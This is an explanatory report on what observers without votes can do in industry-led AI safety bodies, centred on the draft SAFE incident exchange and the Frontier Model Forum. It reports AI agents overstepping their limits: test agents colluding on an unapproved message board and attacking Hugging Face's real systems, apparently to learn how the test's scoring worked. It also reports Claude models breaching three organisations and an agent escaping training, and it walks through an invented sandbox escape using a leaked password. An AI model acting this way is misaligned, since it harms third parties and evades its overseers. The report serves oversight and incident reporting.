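# Observers without control in industry-led AI safety and security bodies

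## Who takes part in industry-led AI safety bodies, and what control means

An industry-led AI safety body is an organisation that companies found, fund or govern to deal with the risks of their own products. These companies are vendors of AI models, tools, chips, cloud computing or security services. Some of the bodies collect reports of incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that people had set for it, and of near misses, which could have become incidents but did not. Others write standards for how to test, secure or monitor a system. Governments, international organisations and civil-society groups have an interest in both kinds of work. A body can include them without giving up any power by making them observers, who attend meetings or receive documents while only the members make decisions.

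Companies have practical reasons to do this work together. When a firm investigates a failure privately, its competitors can't learn from it and may run into the same fault. The vendors behind SAFE, a draft exchange for incident reports, make this argument in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), citing NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example. Shared standards also help customers compare the safety of products, which is hard when each company writes its own test. Testing is also expensive. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a testing organisation to need substantial funds, mostly from industry, to pay for specialists and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

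Competitors who agree on how to release their products can break antitrust law. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies call that law the biggest obstacle to coordination on safety. Some vendors also distrust joint safety work itself. In September 2026, the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and wrote that the real dispute was over who writes the rules and who gets to participate.

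### The outsiders and what they bring

Governments mostly want early warning and duties that they can enforce. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains that on 10 November 2026 Australia announced plans to make frontier AI companies report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models, or face penalties. The same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into OpenAI agents that had got into an Australian government health website, and called the disclosure of that event inadequate. A government that is both victim and rule-maker brings knowledge of the damage and a power to compel that no voluntary body has.

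Multilateral institutions, whose members are states, look for arrangements that work across borders. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, argued that trust comes from inclusive, evidence-based dialogue among governments, industry and civil society. The OECD and similar institutions can also speak for countries without a large AI company.

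Civil-society groups want protection for the people a system affects, and the freedom to complain in public when they do not get it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in Europe, reports that industry representatives carry significant weight in standards work, while civil society and consumer advocates often go unheard. According to the same paper, independent researchers want data. They can find some harms from outside with limited access, but they need to see how a system behaves in use before they can help write a sound standard for it.

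*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives some measure of what outsiders contribute to American rulemaking, based on 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study counts citations, so it cannot show whether the evidence was good or changed anything. It also leaves out attachments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, so it describes organised outsiders better than ordinary people. Commenters can cite only what they have been able to read, and outside research helps least with vendors' own incidents, because the vendors hold the logs.

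### The rights a participant can hold

"Participation" can mean any of nine separate rights. *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) contains examples of how to write them down. It is the rulebook of two standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

- To attend is to sit in the meeting and follow what the members are doing. An outsider with this right alone can prepare for a decision but has no means of changing it.
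- To speak is to put an argument to the members before they decide. Liaison organisations, outside groups that a standards committee formally admits without a vote, usually have at least this much.
- Joining a working group means taking part where people draft the standard or analyse the incident. The wording takes shape there, so a place at this stage can be worth more than a seat at the final meeting.
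- To propose an agenda item is to have a new subject considered. ISO/IEC limit who may propose a field of work that needs a new technical committee: national standards bodies, existing committees, the organisations' own leadership and a few others. A consumer group is not on that list and would need a sponsor.
- Submitting evidence is a weak right unless somebody must reply. ISO/IEC oblige their committees to respond to every comment they receive on a draft.
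- Access to confidential material matters most in incident work, where the public version of an event may be a company's own summary. It has a price, because the promise of secrecy that comes with it can stop an observer from speaking about what it has seen.
- To publish a dissent is to put disagreement on record beside the majority's view. ISO/IEC provide for this in their standardization evaluation groups, which explore possible new fields: these groups cannot vote, and their reports include minority views.
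- To appeal is to ask a higher authority to look at a decision again. The appeal may fail, but it takes the matter out of the hands of the people who made the decision.
- To vote is to have a share in the count.

A body can grant these in almost any combination. This report calls participation non-controlling when a participant holds some of the first eight but has no power to pass or block a decision.

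### Control by vote, veto, money, staffing and agenda

If a board of twelve companies needs two-thirds of all its votes to pass a motion, passing one takes eight votes and blocking one takes at least five. If the board then gives an outside body a thirteenth vote, passing a motion takes nine votes, because two-thirds of thirteen is 8.67.

| The outsider's position | Votes needed | For and against, with four companies opposed | Result |
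|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 8 of 12 | 8 to 4 | Passes |
| Has a vote, opposes | 9 of 13 | 8 to 5 | Fails |
| Has a vote, supports | 9 of 13 | 9 to 4 | Passes |
| Has a vote, abstains | 9 of 13 | 8 to 4 | Fails |

An outsider that can speak but not vote does not affect the count. With a vote, it can join the four companies opposing the motion and block it. But this thirteenth vote can never carry a proposal that the companies could not have passed without it, because eight companies must still agree when the outsider supports a motion, and nine must agree when it opposes one.

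The threshold can matter as much as the extra seat. The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making*, the rules of an industry consortium for computing standards, gives each company one vote and requires 75 per cent of the votes, not counting abstentions. Under that rule, the original board would need nine votes, and the four dissenting companies could block a decision on their own. If a two-thirds rule also excluded abstentions, eight of twelve votes cast would be enough, which would change the last row of the table.

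A veto is the extreme case, in which one participant can stop a decision alone. If the outsider had a vote on this board, it would still need four allies to stop a decision, so it would not have a veto.

Funding and staffing also give companies forms of control that a count of votes would miss. A company that pays much of a body's budget can threaten to leave, whatever the voting rules are, and the staff know it. Hassabis expects industry to supply most of the money for a standards body, which is realistic about costs but would make the body dependent on companies from the start. Staffing can give companies influence even earlier, because whoever picks the chief executive has some influence over every report that the staff later write. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic approached two candidates to lead their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI before the organisation existed, according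 to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Control of the agenda may be the strongest of these, because whoever has it can keep a proposal from ever reaching a vote. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts about how industry influences American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, more than any other channel. On the thirteen-vote board, an outsider with a vote but no right to add agenda items could help block the companies' proposals, but could not get its own incident or draft rule discussed.

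### Why consensus blurs the line

The calculations above assume that a vote is held. Standards committees try to settle a text by consensus before they hold a ballot, and under consensus a participant without a vote may still hold up a decision. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also calls for a process that takes account of all the parties concerned. However, the chair must look for agreement among the members with full voting rights. An observer is a concerned party but not one of those members, so it is unclear from the text how much weight its objection should carry.

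When somebody declares a sustained opposition, the committee's leaders first decide whether it comes from an important part of the interest concerned, judging case by case what that interest is. If they decide it does not, they record the objection and carry on. Otherwise, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed. Under the rules, a sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If doubt remains over a revised draft, a two-thirds majority of the full members voting may be enough to move it to the next stage, and those who still object can appeal.

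A persistent objector without a vote can therefore gain time, a recorded answer and sometimes a change of wording. How much it gains depends largely on the chair, so control by staffing matters here too. On the imaginary board, a chair could hardly dismiss four companies out of twelve as unimportant, but a lone patients' group or labour union would have to persuade the chair that it speaks for an important interest before its objection counted. The Open Group goes a little further on paper. Its chairs must ensure that groups also consider legitimate objections from other organisations, though only members may take part in the decision.

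### The case for a voice without a vote, and the case against

Supporters of industry bodies usually cite speed first. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) reports the argument from proponents of self-regulation that companies, which see technical changes first, can respond to them fastest. This is a good argument for incident notices, which cannot wait for a vote. Under the SAFE draft, companies would have 72 hours to notify customers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The argument is weaker for standards. An ISO/IEC committee draft circulates for at least eight weeks, and the next draft goes out for a twelve-week vote. Much of the delay therefore comes from consultation, which an observer with a right to comment would need anyway.

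Outside groups can also benefit from not having a vote. A watchdog that voted for a standard will find it awkward to criticise it later, and one that voted against it and lost may appear to have accepted the process. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says that funding for civil society must leave groups free to act as watchdogs, whatever their funders' interests are. A voting seat can compromise that freedom too. But lacking a vote does not by itself make an observer independent. An observer that depends on vendors' grants, or has signed a broad secrecy agreement, may have given up both its influence and its freedom to criticise.

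Public bodies may also decline a vote because voting looks like endorsement. Austin describes how Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing of a voluntary safety accord by AI companies in September 2026 and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. If the agency had helped pass a standard that those companies then followed, they could have cited its vote in their defence. A government that lost a vote would instead face the embarrassment of being overruled by a private body it belonged to.

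An observer may, however, lend its reputation to the body and get nothing in return. Evidence from government suggests that being heard often changes little. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 American federal rules, which found that roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court. Some of those comments may have supported the text as it stood, so the figure is not a failure rate. Still, American agencies are legally required to consider comments, while a private body has to consider observers' views only if its own rules require it.

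*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) raises a more basic form of the objection. It argues that many choices in AI regulation are choices about values, so delegating too much of the work to industry is a problem. It proposes that governments set the goals and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.) The private body would then be under public authority, and a non-voting seat on it would matter much less.

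The board example suggests that both sides overstate the importance of a vote. With a single vote, the outsider could have blocked a decision only when four companies already agreed with the outsider. A right to put items on the agenda, or to see the incident file and publish a dissent, might be more useful to an outsider than that vote, and would slow the companies down less.

### Capture

Capture is the term for a body coming to serve the firms it deals with, a fear studied mainly in government regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Limits were looser in states with many farm trucks,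 better roads, and long rail hauls, on which trucks competed less with the railroads. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Later writers firmly associated the idea of capture with Stigler, but he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

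Daniel Carpenter and David Moss have since set a stricter test. Under their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* gives in full, capture means that the industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, so a single bad decision would not qualify. Capture is also a matter of degree, and Carpenter and Moss conclude that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators. Wei and colleagues add that some industry participation is inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need the expertise. Most of the people they interviewed in early 2024 did not think that firms had already captured American AI policy.

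AI has the features that make capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names fast innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Tran and colleagues' findings slightly qualify the second point, since businesses did not overwhelm agencies with technical sources. But an incident exchange depends on information that only vendors have.

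Capture theory needs some adjustment for bodies that companies run from the start, because the companies already control them. It applies once such a body claims to serve a wider public, or once governments rely on its standards. Wei and colleagues count private regulators among the intermediaries through which companies can influence policy indirectly. Capture is also hard to prove. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, admits that the public interest is hard to define and suggests inferring it from the statutes a regulator is supposed to carry out. An industry body has no statute, and its charter is the nearest substitute, so if the charter is vague, an observer has no standard to hold the members to.

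Stigler also observed that politics "automatically admits powerful outsiders to the industry's councils." Regulators had spread television channels to small towns and kept unprofitable railway lines open because people outside the industry pressed for it. Outsiders have no automatic place in a private body, and they join on terms that its members offer or that a government or large customer can extract. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws lessons from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including binding rules on conflicts of interest in dealings between government and industry. In an incident-sharing body, such a rule would at least keep a company's employees from leading the review of that company's failure.

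## The draft incident exchange of the Open Secure AI Alliance

On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft of SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It covers incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The phrase does not specify whether an agency could join a working group, raise a subject or read an incident report. This description is based on the Linux Foundation's post on the draft and press reports about it.

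### The breach at Hugging Face

SAFE followed a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models built by others. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking ability, some of the agents attacked Hugging Face's real systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

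The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In either case, a duty to warn victims would have done little until somebody checked the logs.

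The chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* reports more than 40 founding organisations, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says the alliance's general purpose was to use open technologies to fix and disclose security flaws.

Eight days later, the alliance had more than 120 members and a draft of SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The company breached in July helped write the draft, but OpenAI, whose agents caused the breach, is not a member. Governments and civil-society groups probably had little say in a text written so quickly.

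### What members would report

According to Axios, members would have to report three kinds of event: an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission, an AI system breaches confidential information, or an agent keeps probing a live system after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company that mistook a real system for a simulated one would still have to report what happened. This matters because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, and the accident is that it attacks the wrong system. Without such a rule, a company could have called many of the summer's incidents testing errors and not reported them.

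All three kinds of event concern security. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice, or a hiring program that rejects older applicants, does not obviously fit any of them. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations Development Programme official who reviewed the draft in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, also found that it dealt mainly with security incidents. Unless it could first get the list of reportable events extended, a patients' group or a labour union would learn much less from the exchange than a national cybersecurity agency would, however broad its rights as an observer.

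Members would have to keep detailed evidence. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), this could include the instructions given to the agent, records of its steps and tool use, system logs and settings, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the credentials involved, any human approvals, and a complete timeline. Much of this comes from the harness, the software around a model that lets it observe its surroundings and take actions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the agent's flight recorder, which cybersecurity experts could open after an accident.

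A reviewer could use the harness records to check a company's summary of an incident, for example by seeing when the agent first left its permitted area and whether an alarm went off. But those records may contain passwords, customers' data and details of how a product works, so nobody is likely to give them to a large group of observers.

### Members and observers

Press accounts differ on what status governments would have. Virtualization & Cloud Review lists the proposed members as model developers, companies that deploy AI, enterprise customers, independent security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, government and standards organisations, and providers of evaluation, hosting, cloud and tools. Axios reports that government agencies would be observers, and CircleID reports that both governments and standards bodies would be. The most likely explanation is that the draft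 counts all of these groups as participants but gives governments and standards bodies the lower status of observer.

Neither Axios nor Virtualization & Cloud Review names consumer, labour or rights groups, although Axios ends its list with "other groups". Among outsiders, independent researchers have the clearest claim to membership. A rights organisation that employs a security specialist might join on that basis, but it would be admitted for its technical skill and have no recognised role in representing people harmed by an incident. Multilateral institutions have an even weaker claim, since Accascina found no international public institution anywhere in the document.

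The published accounts include little about observers' rights beyond their lack of control. The Linux Foundation calls SAFE a working group and promises collaborative analysis of incidents, but does not explain whether observers would take part in the analysis or hear about it afterwards. No account mentions a right to put items on the agenda. An agency that had been attacked could presumably submit its own evidence, but no reported rule would require SAFE to examine it.

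It is unclear who would have access to confidential reports, even among members. Many members compete with one another, and rivals could learn a product's weaknesses from a full incident file, so it seems unlikely that more than a hundred companies would all read it. A small staff or panel would probably handle the files. If so, a seat on that panel, or at least the right to question it, would be more useful to an observer than a seat at general meetings.

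While the draft is open for comment, outsiders can propose changes to its wording, a right that SAFE's observers might not keep. The Linux Foundation invited AI developers, researchers, standards organisations and the wider security community to raise issues and suggest edits on GitHub, a website where programmers edit shared files. An organisation outside the alliance can therefore propose an observer clause to the companies. However, the Foundation did not promise in its post that every comment would be answered, which ISO/IEC's rules require for standards, or say who decides which changes to accept.

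Membership of the alliance is separate from membership of SAFE. The Open Secure AI Alliance's web page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites "industry, researchers, and government partners" to join and to help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators. An agency might therefore be a partner in the alliance but only an observer in SAFE, while its fellow partners try to influence agencies like it. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was open about this motive in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), where he described discussions in Washington about new AI laws and said Nvidia was trying "to get ahead of the conversation". This is not improper, but an agency that joins should expect members to lobby it, and should keep the staff who attend separate from those who write its rules.

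### Control of the findings

Under the draft, SAFE should be neutral, and neither one company nor one segment of the industry should be able to control what it concludes. The Linux Foundation also lists independent governance, with stakeholders from across the AI field, among the core principles. Its post gives no seat limit or voting threshold to put either idea into practice.

A board could meet the neutrality rule and still have no member who represents the public. Suppose the twelve-company board imagined earlier, with its two-thirds rule, had four model developers, four cloud companies and four security firms. No segment could pass or block a finding alone, but vendors would hold all twelve seats. If the segments shared an interest, for example in playing down how often agents escape, the neutrality rule would offer no protection.

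The segments will often disagree, though, and SAFE's proposed way of reviewing incidents makes this more likely. A review would cover the model, its safeguards, the tools it used, the environment it ran in, monitoring, human operations and dependencies on suppliers. Reviewers would also ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had undermined a control that the company relied on. Different vendors may supply these parts. After an escape, the model's developer and the company whose network hosted it each have a reason to blame the other. An observer with no product in the chain could be useful in that argument if it had the technical knowledge to follow it.

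SAFE would turn its findings into recommendations, where the commercial interests are more direct. For when an agent reaches a real system, the draft lists possible controls such as blocking all outgoing network traffic by default, limiting the agent to approved targets, and stopping it automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain. SAFE could also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to use. Alliance members contribute their own products to its wider set of defences. Microsoft, for instance, has a system in which several agents work together to find software bugs, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise has contributed work on digital identities for software services.

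A recommendation that matched one member's product would be worth money to that member. It might still be right, since the firms that understand a control best are often those that sell it. An observer could reduce the risk of abuse by asking reviewers to declare their interests in writing and by asking for recommendations that describe what a control must achieve without naming a technique that only one firm offers.

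Accascina's CircleID article considers the related question of who decides what becomes public. He would let the company involved correct errors and point out concrete risks in publishing, but not decide alone whether publication was safe. Individual reports would stay confidential, and the lessons would be public by default. Any exception would need a written reason, a time limit and the possibility of review. Under terms like these, an observer that objected to secrecy could ask to see the reason for it without needing a vote.

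### A sandbox escape, step by step

An invented case shows how the deadlines would work. A software company is testing a new agent in a sandbox, a computer environment that should be cut off from the outside world. The testers have told the agent that every machine it can reach is part of the exercise. But the hosting company has left a network connection open by mistake, and the agent uses it to find a real server at a firm that stores records for dentists. It logs in with a leaked password and copies a file. An engineer notices this in the logs at 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 March 2027.

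The company must first warn the records firm, as soon as possible. It has 72 hours to notify exposed customers, and because weekends count, that deadline is 10 a.m. on Sunday. Under Axios's timeline, the first confidential report to SAFE is due within four business days, or by Wednesday 10 March if the count begins the day after discovery.

SAFE may therefore not learn of an incident for almost a week, and an observer that depended on SAFE would learn no sooner, whatever its rights of access. A government that wants early warning of attacks on dentists' records would have to arrange it with the records firm or pass a law that requires it. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the reporting period starts when an incident happens or when the company discovers it. If it starts at discovery, as in this example, a company that rarely reads its logs has more time to report.

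From 10 March onwards, the level of access makes a difference. The three levels in the table are illustrations, not terms of the draft. Aggregates are totals across many incidents. A redacted report describes one incident without names, passwords or trade secrets, and a full report is the file the company sent.

| Deadline | An observer with aggregates | An observer with redacted reports | An observer with full reports |
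|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March: first confidential report | Learns nothing about this case until the next totals come out | Can ask whether other members have the same open connection, and propose a warning | Can compare the company's timeline with the logs; a cyber agency could look for further victims |
| 3 April: preliminary public report, "when appropriate" | Reads what the public reads, and has no way of knowing if a report is missing | Can spot a cause that the public version leaves out, and ask for its inclusion | Can challenge a factual claim with the evidence at hand, though perhaps only in private |
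| 2 June: update on repairs | Can watch whether similar escapes become rarer over the following year | Can check that the repair deals with the control that failed | Can ask for a test of the repair and examine the result |

The step on 3 April depends heavily on the words "when appropriate". Axios reports that members would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days under that condition, but no published account explains who judges whether it is met. The dentists' records firm may want to delay publication while it repairs its server, which is a sound reason. The software company may want a delay because it is about to launch the agent. An observer with redacted reports could tell the two reasons apart, or at least ask which applied, but an observer with only totals would not know there was anything to ask about.

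Aggregates are still worth having if they are detailed enough. Suppose SAFE received 40 reports in its first year, 10 of them described escapes from a test environment, and an open network connection caused 7 of those escapes. An observer could use these totals to argue for a standard on network isolation, but could not tell whether seven hosting companies had each made a mistake or one company had made the same mistake seven times. Redacted reports could show which, without naming anyone, if they always used the same code for the same supplier.

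The totals also depend on how the reviewers classify events. If they filed four of the ten escapes under "configuration error", the published figure would be six, and nobody who saw only the totals would notice. An observer with limited access could therefore benefit more from a right to help write the categories than from another meeting a year.

Redaction can't hide who was involved in a famous case. Everyone in the industry would recognise the Hugging Face breach from a description of 700 cooperating agents, even with the names removed. Full access avoids that problem, but it would probably come with a secrecy agreement, which could stop a consumer group from warning the people it represents about an unrepaired fault. Such a group may be better off with redacted reports that it is free to discuss. The full file is more useful to a cyber agency that can act on what it learns without announcing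 it.

### Accascina's case for public institutions

Accascina agrees with much of the industry's position. He thinks companies build faster than governments can agree, and that they should continue. He wants international institutions to have a recognised role in writing the incident categories, the machine-readable report format and the tests, and in spreading anonymised lessons, but without a veto or access to the confidential reports. The OECD already runs a monitor of AI incidents and has worked on a common reporting framework, so it could help make SAFE's categories compatible with others. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and regional bodies could pass lessons on to countries with few members in the alliance.

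The figures in the invented case make this a better offer than it may seem. An institution that helped to define "escape" would affect every later total without reading any confidential files. But it could not check how reviewers applied the definition. A small addition would strengthen Accascina's plan. For example, the institution could classify a yearly sample of redacted reports itself and compare its results with SAFE's.

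He also wants these institutions involved before SAFE's pilot phase ends, and he wants all the countries represented to have fair access to the pilot. By the end of the pilot, he argues, the categories and working relationships will have settled, and those inside will be accumulating the evidence. His precedent is ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet names and addresses. The process that led to ICANN began with a 1998 US government paper, to which Accascina contributed, and he thinks the mistake was to assume that international legitimacy could come later. The United States did not hand over its stewardship role until 2016.

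The precedent supports the point about timing better than the point about power. Everyone who uses the internet depends on a common system of names, so the body that coordinated it could not avoid arguments over legitimacy, whereas a country that dislikes SAFE can ignore it or support another scheme. But incident categories tend to last, because changing them makes old and new figures hard to compare. That alone is a good reason for the OECD to comment on the draft now. Accascina is as critical of public institutions as of the companies on this point. He tells the institutions to stop relying on summit speeches, formally request SAFE's aggregated findings, and offer help with categories, distribution and training in return.

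### The risk of reporting

A company that reported an incident to SAFE would get no legal protection for doing so. NASA's aviation reporting system gives pilots limited immunity, but under the SAFE draft "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, points out that an opposing lawyer could demand in court the records a company keeps so that others can learn from them. It predicts that companies will respond rationally by withholding information.

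Nvidia's Julien Soriano was more hopeful, telling Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The alliance is counting on the habit in cybersecurity of exchanging information about attackers, but that habit may not carry over so easily. A company that describes an attack by criminals presents itself as a victim, whereas a SAFE report would often describe damage that the company's own agent had done to someone else. Nvidia is also one of the drafters, and Soriano was speaking in the week of the launch, before anyone had filed a report.

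The lack of protection affects observers too. If a regulator sits in the meeting, a company's lawyers may advise it to leave out whatever the regulator could act on. This is probably the best argument for keeping a regulator away from full reports. The argument is weaker for a statistics office or a standards body, which cannot punish anyone, and the draft may be too hasty in treating all public bodies alike. Excluding regulators also wouldn't protect companies much, because a regulator that learned of an incident by other means would keep whatever power it had to demand the records.

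In a reader comment on Accascina's CircleID article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that a voluntary scheme can work. He writes that air traffic controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft go wrong without a report from the pilot, while the public learned of the summer's AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. He adds that Anthropic did not examine its own logs until OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

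One of Flores's examples suggests that hosting companies could also report incidents. When an agent called ROME escaped during training at Alibaba, a cloud firewall detected it, and the team first took it for an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent by matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. So a host can sometimes see an escape before the developer understands it. SAFE's proposed membership includes hosting companies, and a rule that let them report incidents on customers' systems would make the exchange less dependent on developers reporting their own. Reporting a paying customer would put a host in a difficult position, which an observer agency could ease by accepting such reports itself.

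The draft does not seem to include penalties either. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* calls SAFE a proposed set of guidelines, and the Linux Foundation writes that it would focus on learning rather than blame or enforcement. A company that missed the 30-day deadline might face only embarrassment, and only if others found out. An observer could apply some pressure if SAFE published how many reports arrived on time, which would not reveal any company's secrets.

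### From Nvidia to the Linux Foundation

Nvidia's leading role was an obvious problem for an alliance that promised neutrality, and TinyFish listed a governance structure among the things SAFE still lacked. On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, as The Stack reported in *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The Foundation, a partner from the first day, describes its role as providing neutral ground for competing companies.

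This makes it harder for Nvidia to dominate the other companies, but it does less for anyone who is not a company. An arrangement can treat Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco fairly and still give a consumer group no say, so the move does not settle what observers may do.

The alliance's website has a link for joining but doesn't list fees, voting rules or a special membership class for non-profits and governments. Other Linux Foundation projects show what such rules could look like, although the alliance may well choose different ones.

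- The Linux Foundation's agreement for the Confidential Computing Consortium, which supports technology for protecting data while computers process it, requires every member to join the Foundation as well. The consortium's governing board can amend its charter with the Foundation's approval.
- In a similar agreement for a financial-technology project, the Linux Foundation reserves the right to refuse an applicant.
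- Platinum members pay $350,000 and have a guaranteed seat on the governing board at a foundation for AI agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. The foundation also has an associate class.
- Working groups are open to anyone, member or not, under OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023). A governing board oversees the foundation, which works on the security of open-source software.

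The last of these would suit observers best, and the alliance already plans to work with OpenSSF on shared standards. Few civil-society groups could afford a board seat at the third's price, but joining an open working group requires only staff time. SAFE could not copy the model completely, because confidential incident files cannot be shared with an open group. But it could let anyone join the group that writes categories and tests, while a smaller group bound to secrecy handles the files.

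Admission is also a form of control. In October, Weatherford told Tech.eu that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds of companies", and that there were some organisations "that you may not want to be part of this". He did not give the criteria. Some vetting makes sense for a body that will hold descriptions of unrepaired faults. But an applicant that does not know the criteria cannot show that it meets them, and a group that has publicly criticised a large member might wonder whether that counted against it. Publishing a list of reasons for refusal and allowing appeals to someone outside the alliance would reduce that doubt.

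Weatherford also cited the queue when Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was not a member. He did not say whether OpenAI had applied. Google, Anthropic and Meta are not members either. The alliance grew out of an open letter that called on the White House to support open-source AI. Tech.eu cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, so at least these two seem to have no objection in principle to the alliance's cause.

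The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic weakens SAFE where it most needs reports, because the two companies ran the tests behind the summer's best-known incidents. Members that build agents on their models would still have to report what the agents did, but a review of the model itself would need help from its developer, which would have no duty to give it. A government that joined SAFE as an observer would therefore learn a good deal about how companies deploy agents but much less about what happens inside the leading laboratories.

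In early September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced on 19 October that the company had joined the alliance, but did not mention SAFE. As of December 2026, the alliance appears not to have publicly announced a final text, a start date or a fuller definition of what a non-controlling observer may do.

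## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the large developers missing from SAFE, already exchange security information through their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents. The Forum invites outsiders into parts of its work but gives them no right to take part. Press reports on the Authority mention no role for outsiders.

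### The Forum's members, board and money

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a non-profit, but its members control it. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies make up the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the companies' fees pay for the work. The Forum does not lobby, and it concentrates on large dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

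Only companies that work with the most advanced models can join the Frontier Model Forum. The 2024 criteria in the Forum's *Membership* required applicants to prove that they could develop or deploy such models at scale, to publish guidelines for evaluating the models' risks, and to promise financial support for at least three years. Applicants also had to have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release.

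The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Developers some months behind the leaders can therefore meet this membership requirement, but a regulator, university or labour union cannot, because it has no model to submit.

In the launch text, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum's founders originally promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy and priorities. They also planned to consult governments and civil society within weeks. Campus Technology (2023) listed both the advisory board and an executive board among the founders' plans. The Forum's current governance description mentions the operating board and the director but no advisory board. If one exists, outsiders can't tell from that description who sits on it or what it may see.

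### What the members exchange

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only member companies take part, and they share three kinds of information.

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request that gets past the model's safeguards.
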